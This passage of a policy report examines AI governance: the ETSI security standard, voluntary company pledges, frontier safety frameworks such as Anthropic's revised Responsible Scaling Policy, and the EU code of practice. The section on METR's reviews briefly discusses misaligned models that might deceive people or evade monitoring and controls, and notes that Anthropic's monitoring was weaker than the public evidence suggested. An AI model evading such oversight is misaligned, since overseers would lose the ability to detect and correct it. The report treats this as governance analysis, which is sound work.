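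The balance between mandatory and recommended provisions varies by subject. All six provisions on the supply chain use "shall", as do five of the six on infrastructure. But most of the provisions on human oversight (four of five), testing and evaluation (four of six) and monitoring a system's behaviour (three of four) use "should". The standard is therefore strictest on conventional security practice and less strict where methods for AI are less settled. That may be realistic, but it leaves some of the checks most specific to AI as recommendations.

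As with the UK code, an organisation has to follow the "shall" provisions of EN 304 223 only if it wants to claim that it meets the standard, or if a law or contract requires it to. ETSI even bars the word "must" from its standards, except in quotations. The deadlines in the document apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A "shall" provision could become legally binding if a government refers to it in legislation, as Britain did with four provisions of the device standard.

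Unlike the device standard, EN 304 223 does not generally require organisations to record why they skipped a recommendation. Its only equivalent is a rule that an organisation using a poorly documented or poorly secured model "shall" be able to justify this in writing, for example because no other supplier existed, and share the document with its users.

There don't yet seem to be any figures on how many organisations follow the AI code or the standard. The government's call for views provides a rough baseline, finding that 47% of organisations that used AI before the code had no specific security practices for it. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, a DSIT official, says the government hopes to encourage adoption through measures including training, workshops and conformity assessment. Hall also expects organisations to cite the standard in their purchasing requirements,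 which would give AI developers a commercial reason to follow it. Researchers could begin measuring adoption with the provision on flaw-reporting policies, since they can check developers' websites for these, as they have done with device manufacturers since 2018.

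## AI companies' pledges to governments: what was adopted without a duty to explain

Researchers have measured how far AI companies kept a set of pledges they made to the US government in 2023. Companies have since made two more sets of pledges, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. None of these pledges carries a penalty or a duty to explain, so they are recommended provisions. But a company that signs has publicly said it will follow the practice, so it has more to lose if someone finds out that it didn't.

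### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies would:

- have staff and outside experts probe major new models for dangers and weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming;
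- share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance through watermarks;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations;
- research risks to society, such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

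The commitments contain no deadlines or penalties and name nobody to monitor progress. Those about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best, so a company could release a weaker model without testing or reporting on it. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

A binding rule followed within months. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. That is a point in favour of pledges, though perhaps a small one, since there is little reason to repeal a promise that requires little of companies.

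### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

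The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also scored above 70%. Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% | 14 of 16 companies got full marks |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
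| Research on risks to society | 55% | 2 showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 7 showed internal testing and 8 showed external testing |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it supported public understanding of AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
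| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 companies scored zero |

The study's abstract gives a lower average for the security of model weights, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the detailed table. This commitment has the lowest average with either score.

The study's main limitation is that it scores only public disclosure, so a practice a company keeps private counts as absent. This matters most for weight security, where a company could protect its weights very well but score zero because it reasonably withholds details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more. The low score is therefore only weak evidence that companies neglect weight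 security, though it is good evidence that outsiders can't check it.

The pledge to publish reports is different because the companies promised disclosure itself. A company that released a model covered by the commitments without publishing a safety evaluation broke its promise, even if it evaluated the model privately. Eleven of the 16 companies published no such evaluation for their leading model, although the commitments may not have covered some of those models.

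Other features of the scoring raise the results. Most companies earned full marks for watermarking because they made no models that generate sound or images. Without that commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government agency. The average could therefore overstate or understate what the companies did.

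### Whether the 2023 commitments changed anything

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against roughly 43% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group had only two more months to act, and the researchers suspect that those companies' businesses already suited the commitments better. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have red-teamed their models without the pledge. The study has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't show how much of the 53% is due to the pledge.

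The companies' own accounts were more favourable. The original signatories told the regulatory news service MLex that they were testing new systems internally and externally before release and sharing what they learned about risks. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with such claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

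The government had not set up any reporting, so the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute, wrote to signatories to request a written statement of the specific actions they had taken. Unusually, Anthropic published a page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend making this kind of disclosure standard, for instance through a report six months after signing.

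### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Their central promise was that each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which risks became intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

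Around ten of the 16 companies had published something by the Paris summit, several of them shortly before it. The document from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was only a draft. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a framework, but two of these, the start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia, were not among the original 16. That leaves ten original signatories, or 63%, so the number hardly changed in the ten months after the deadline. The six missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu.

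The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline and did not require the six companies that missed it to explain why. Some may have thought their models too weak to pose severe risks, which would be a good reason. Others may have simply let the date pass. A comply-or-explain provision would have required each company to publish either a framework or a reason for not having one, which would have helped readers tell these cases apart.

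Even so, the Seoul commitments are better evidence of changed practice than the 2023 ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Of the 13 signatories without one, seven went on to publish one, most close to the deadline. The timing suggests that the pledge at least determined when they published. The pledge may not have been their only reason to publish, since the EU had adopted its AI Act by then and companies could expect to need such a document anyway.

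Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists. Only someone with access to the company can tell whether it would really stop work on a dangerous model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes 12 companies publishing or updating frameworks in 2025 as an expansion of industry commitments, but that figure, too, only counts documents.

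### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

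Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord was one page long and set no penalties or timeline. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, though both had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul.

The dates came two months later, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. They appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

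| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

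None of these deadlines had arrived by 6 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping to them. Rugaber and colleagues also observe that the companies were already taking some of the pledged steps in some form or had promised them before. For example, five of the six committed in 2023 to outside red-teaming, though testing a model is a different job from auditing a company's controls.

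The dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, but a company could meet most of these deadlines with modest effort. It could hire an auditor on 31 December, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit, and give that auditor a narrow task. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The purpose of the controls is clearer and includes ensuring that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but an outsider would need to see the standards to know whether they are demanding.

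The task force is a more promising addition. The White House named nobody to follow up the 2023 commitments, but this time officials have met the companies and agreed on dates. The group has also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might therefore risk more than embarrassment. But it would be punished for the false claim, so a company that openly dropped the accord would probably be safe.

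### How common enforcement is in AI soft law

Weak enforcement is normal for documents of this kind. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's 2021 survey, *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 634 programmes that governments, companies and other organisations had published by 2019. Fewer than a third publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism. The true share may be higher if some organisations have internal procedures they don't publicise. Published mechanisms may also go unused.

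The survey predates all three pledges. By its standard, the 2023 commitments belong with the majority, and the accord might belong with the minority because of its task force and board committees. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, including EU law and the American regulation of medical devices. In this one analyst's judgement, the voluntary commitments of frontier developers are the weakest in design, but Rost included them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

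### The defence of pledges

Companies can adopt pledges quickly. They signed the 2026 accord a week after the idea came up in conversation at a state dinner, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies can be slower to carry out what they sign. More than a year after most companies had signed the 2023 commitments, fewer than half of the 16 had published evidence of internal red-teaming, which is probably among the easiest of the promises to carry out. Leaving dates out of the 2026 accord also saved time, but settling them took two more months.

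A pledge can also cross borders more easily than a law. The Seoul signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and no single legislature could have imposed the same duty on all of them directly. But in practice, adoption was lower outside the United States. METR's list of companies with frameworks includes seven of the nine American signatories and three of the seven others (Cohere, G42 and Naver). These numbers are small, and the American group contains most of the companies at the frontier, so nationality may not explain the difference.

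Flexibility is useful while nobody knows which methods work. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, which lawmakers can then learn from. The accord allows for later legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators even without a new law. The organization runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in this view.

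Later laws partly support this argument. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, and adds a penalty for not following them. Developers must also describe how they secure unreleased model weights, the practice that scored lowest in the 2023 study. The EU code of practice likewise covers frameworks, security and outside evaluation. Lawmakers may not have copied the pledges, since researchers were recommending the same practices to both companies and governments. But the pledges probably helped by showing that large developers could tolerate such rules. Lawmakers mostly took up the promises about severe risks, while vague promises, such as helping with society's greatest challenges, were hard to turn into legal duties.

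The FRONTIER Act had already proposed a compulsory annual audit in July 2026, two months before the companies promised in the accord to hire outside auditors voluntarily. The accord could prepare the industry for such a law by giving auditors experience, but it could also weaken the case for passing one. The administration has said that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Members of Congress who oppose the bill can now point out that the largest developers have already agreed to audits.

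## Companies' own safety frameworks: commitments, intentions and recommendations to industry

A safety framework like those companies promised at Seoul can contain firm commitments, intentions and recommendations to other companies, so outsiders learn little about what a company has to do from knowing that it has one. The company decides which category each provision belongs to, and it can usually change this later.

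### Levels of commitment within one framework

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is unusually open about how firm each of its promises is. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains at least six levels of firmness.

| Level | Anthropic's wording | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Seven months without a report |
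| Commitment to follow or report | It will keep to the safeguards it describes "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | An important change that it doesn't report |
| Public goal | Its safety roadmap contains goals that are "not hard commitments" | Failing to report progress, but not missing the goal |
| Stated intention | "we would strongly consider pausing" | Practically nothing |
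| Commitment that depends on competitors | It will delay a model without a strong safety case until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Going ahead while it is clearly in front |
| Recommendation to the industry | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models won't enable catastrophes | Nothing, since Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

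Anthropic promises to follow the safeguards it describes or report deviations, which is a comply-or-explain provision it imposes on itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a departure from such a safeguard. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic told them, four months after it ended.

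OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework present certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do little for society if only one company adopted them.

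Companies can face fines under laws such as California's SB 53 for breaking some promises of this kind, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document. If Anthropic broke a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the main harm to the company would probably be to its reputation.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

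The next few versions kept the pause but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment, from three months to six. It also dropped some specific testing rules, including one on how much computing power to spend drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.

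In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats that one of its security standards had to protect against. It argued that too few employees could do this to affect the risk much, and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. However, it made the change in the same month it first released models under that standard. The company records each revision and usually gives a reason, which is more than many of its competitors do. Even so, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient.

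The biggest change came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
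- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These two commitments don't cover the situation that people worried about a race fear most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would be free to continue in that case. Judging whether the commitments apply also requires good evidence about competitors' unreleased models and private safety work, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to do so.

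The company has turned much of what it used to require of itself for future models into recommendations to the industry. It recommends that developers of the most capable models be able to protect them even against hackers working for top-tier states and against the developers' own chief executives. Its own plan for models at that level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that the risk will be low.

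The rewrite reduced what Anthropic promises to do, but it also requires the company to disclose more. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months that sets out the remaining risk from its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors.

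### Whether a pause by one company reduces risk

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

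Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's work carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 6%, for a total of about 8%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6%. The argument that pausing increases total risk therefore holds only if the pause raises the rival's risk by more than two percentage points, for instance because the rival had been relying on the careful developer's safety research. The pause could also lower the rival's risk if the rival feels less pressure to rush or if a government is persuaded to act.

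The argument that a careful company shouldn't pause because others would continue also depends on that company doing a lot of good by staying at the frontier and losing much of this influence if it paused. This may be true, but it is hard to check, and any developer that thinks of itself as the careful one can make the same argument.

Critics reply that a promise is of little use if a company can revise it when it becomes costly. Anthropic's original commitment to pause was meant for when competition made stopping expensive, and the company withdrew it because it expected that to happen. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among actions that cast doubt on the company's commitment to safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly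 steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict filters against biological misuse and the delay of a powerful model.

Those steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But outsiders can't use them to predict what it will do next time, as a commitment is meant to let them do. If the company would never have kept its promise to pause, though, it is better for everyone to know that now than for governments to rely on the promise.

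Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks its policies have focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from today's chatbots. The old pause would not have addressed that objection either.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led a public statement against Anthropic. The statement charges that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The signatories ranged from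 safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't all want Anthropic to restore the commitment.

The statement appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. Any concern investors had about the weaker commitment did not keep them from buying, which suggests that shareholders may not enforce safety promises.

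Less than two weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This suggests that a company may hold back without a standing promise to do so. However, pausing releases does not stop development. Anthropic gives up sales but can still use its newest models for research, so its position at the frontier is at much less risk than it would be under the development pause it used to promise.

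### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's rewrite, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

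Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The study's "peer ceiling" combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, it uses Anthropic's 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which the median was zero. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54% overall, three times the median.

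| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, probably because companies can copy governance practices from other industries without solving any scientific problem. Seven of the 12 companies, for example, scored zero for involving an internal audit. METR had counted all 12 policies it examined as covering accountability, so evidently a framework can mention a subject without committing the company to much.

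Companies would score lowest on analysis even if they copied their competitors' best practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, so they have little good practice to copy. This also limits what a law can achieve by making current best practice compulsory.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the researchers' standard, which is based on an ideal framework that one of them helped design. Scoring also involves judgement. The 54% is probably a little too high, because it uses the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, and some of those may have been too generous. Like METR's count, the study covers only what companies wrote.

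### Why vague wording makes commitments uncheckable

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Suppose a company writes that it "may consider pausing if risks are severe". Pausing would keep that promise, but so might releasing the model, since the company may have considered pausing and decided against it, or judged that the risks weren't severe. Nobody can show whether the company kept its promise, because no action would clearly break it.

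An outsider can check a promise more easily if the company names an observable trigger, a required action and a date. Anthropic's commitment on risk reports has all three. It took effect on 24 February 2026, and anyone can see that the August report appeared within six months. A company could also promise that if a model passes a specified test, it will not release the model until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards, but only someone who could see the results could check that promise.

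Companies have an honest reason to be vague, because they are writing about models that don't exist yet and a precise rule may turn out to be wrong. In its July revision, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new wording, a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them but other factors kept the overall pace steady. The change may be a sensible clarification, but it took effect only a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for the August report, and whether those models had crossed the threshold was soon disputed.

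Some companies also measure their risk against their competitors' risk. These companies can weaken their safeguards without breaking their commitments if their competitors have already done so, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

### METR's review of Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a much fuller explanation than company governance reports do. On misalignment, which here means models pursuing harmful aims of their own, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned, and that even if they were severely misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

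In October 2026, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter its conclusions.

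The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. If the next model is much better at deceiving people or evading controls, the main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will be gone, and the company will have to rely on its safeguards and training, which the reviewers found less convincing.

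The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also included examples that the company had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have come away with too favourable a view.

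The dispute about automated research is similar. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One criterion for that threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR had much more access for this review, including extensive internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions were defensible, but only readers of the private one could see how close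 the company's estimate was to two.

Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and may even be about safety, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same explanation.

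A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A knowledgeable outside reviewer can still get a company to explain itself better, which individual investors rarely managed with British boards. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then published a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Getting a company to change its safeguards is harder, and METR has no power to require it.

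### Who selects and pays the reviewers

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but under the Responsible Scaling Policy it must consult its board and get the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on business from AI companies. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review.

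The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable. In August it did not think its models were, so it apparently did not need to get the report reviewed. A company in this position could avoid a compulsory review by judging its models to be just below the threshold, even though that judgement most needs checking.

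Payment is a smaller problem in METR's case than in ordinary auditing, where the company being audited pays the auditor. METR is a non-profit and has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But it can't do this work unless companies give it access, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

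Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it clearly is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The reviews METR published afterwards were more critical than these ties might suggest, but outsiders can't tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher.

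Access has improved since the October review. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, but kept the right to redact it and did so heavily in November. METR may disclose that redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them.

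Amodei compared METR's arrangement with Anthropic to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Those supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't send them away. But as Gyges points out, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

More access also doesn't give reviewers a standard to judge against. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's policy does provide for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Compliance is easier to judge, but a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous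 model.

Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four withheld information that was important to the conclusions, which suggests that heavy redaction isn't inevitable. But participation was voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

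## The EU code of practice: a voluntary route to meeting a legal duty

Unlike METR, the European Commission can examine AI companies' models and internal data without their consent. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can also fine companies that break the rules. The Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice describes in detail one way to meet them.

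### Article 55 and the two ways to comply

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the EU market. Companies that provide them must:

- evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce large-scale risks to the public;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
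- adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025. They are mandatory but vague. A company could reasonably wonder how often it must test a model, or whether its security must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it with comments from companies and civil society. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55.

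A company that follows this chapter can use it to show that it meets Article 55. A company that doesn't must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This is stricter than comply-or-explain, which would only require the company to publish its reasons. For example, a developer that decided not to let outside evaluators test a new model would have to convince the AI Office that its own testing was adequate. If the testing was inadequate, the developer would be breaking the law even if it had explained its decision honestly.

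| What the company does | Its position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Signs the code and follows it | It can rely on the code to show that it complies |
| Signs the code but skips a measure | It has broken a promise, and has to show in some other way that it meets the legal duty |
| Doesn't sign, but has adequate measures of its own | It complies, but has to explain and demonstrate this to the AI Office |
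| Doesn't sign, and its measures are inadequate | It breaks the law and risks a fine |

The AI Office is also better placed to judge what companies tell it than the investors who judge British companies' explanations. Signatories to the safety chapter must give it their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. If they change the framework, they must record how and why. At least once a year after releasing a model, they must assess whether they have followed the framework and note any lapses and the reasons for them. METR had to publish its review of Anthropic's automated research with most of the best evidence blacked out. The AI Office can read such material, though the public still can't.

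### What a company gains by signing

Commentators disagree about the legal benefit of signing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the benefit as a "presumption of compliance". When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

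Under Article 55, companies "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but they get a presumption of conformity only by following a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory to the code therefore has an accepted way of making its case, but the Commission can still find that it did not comply.

The European Commission comes closer to promising signatories less scrutiny than to promising them smaller fines. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories adhere to the code, and it may question other companies more often because it will know less about how they comply. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but doesn't guarantee a reduction.

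The European Commission also said it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they hadn't carried out all of them immediately after signing, since some, such as those on cybersecurity, take time.

The main benefit of signing is thus a cheaper and more predictable way of dealing with the regulator. That may be enough to attract a company that already comes close to following the code. A company that would have to make large changes has less reason to sign, because it can withdraw its signature at any time and try to persuade the AI Office that it meets Article 55 by doing less.

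### One commitment in detail

Under Commitment 6 of the safety chapter, signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. This adds little to Article 55, which is worded almost identically, but two measures under the commitment are more detailed.

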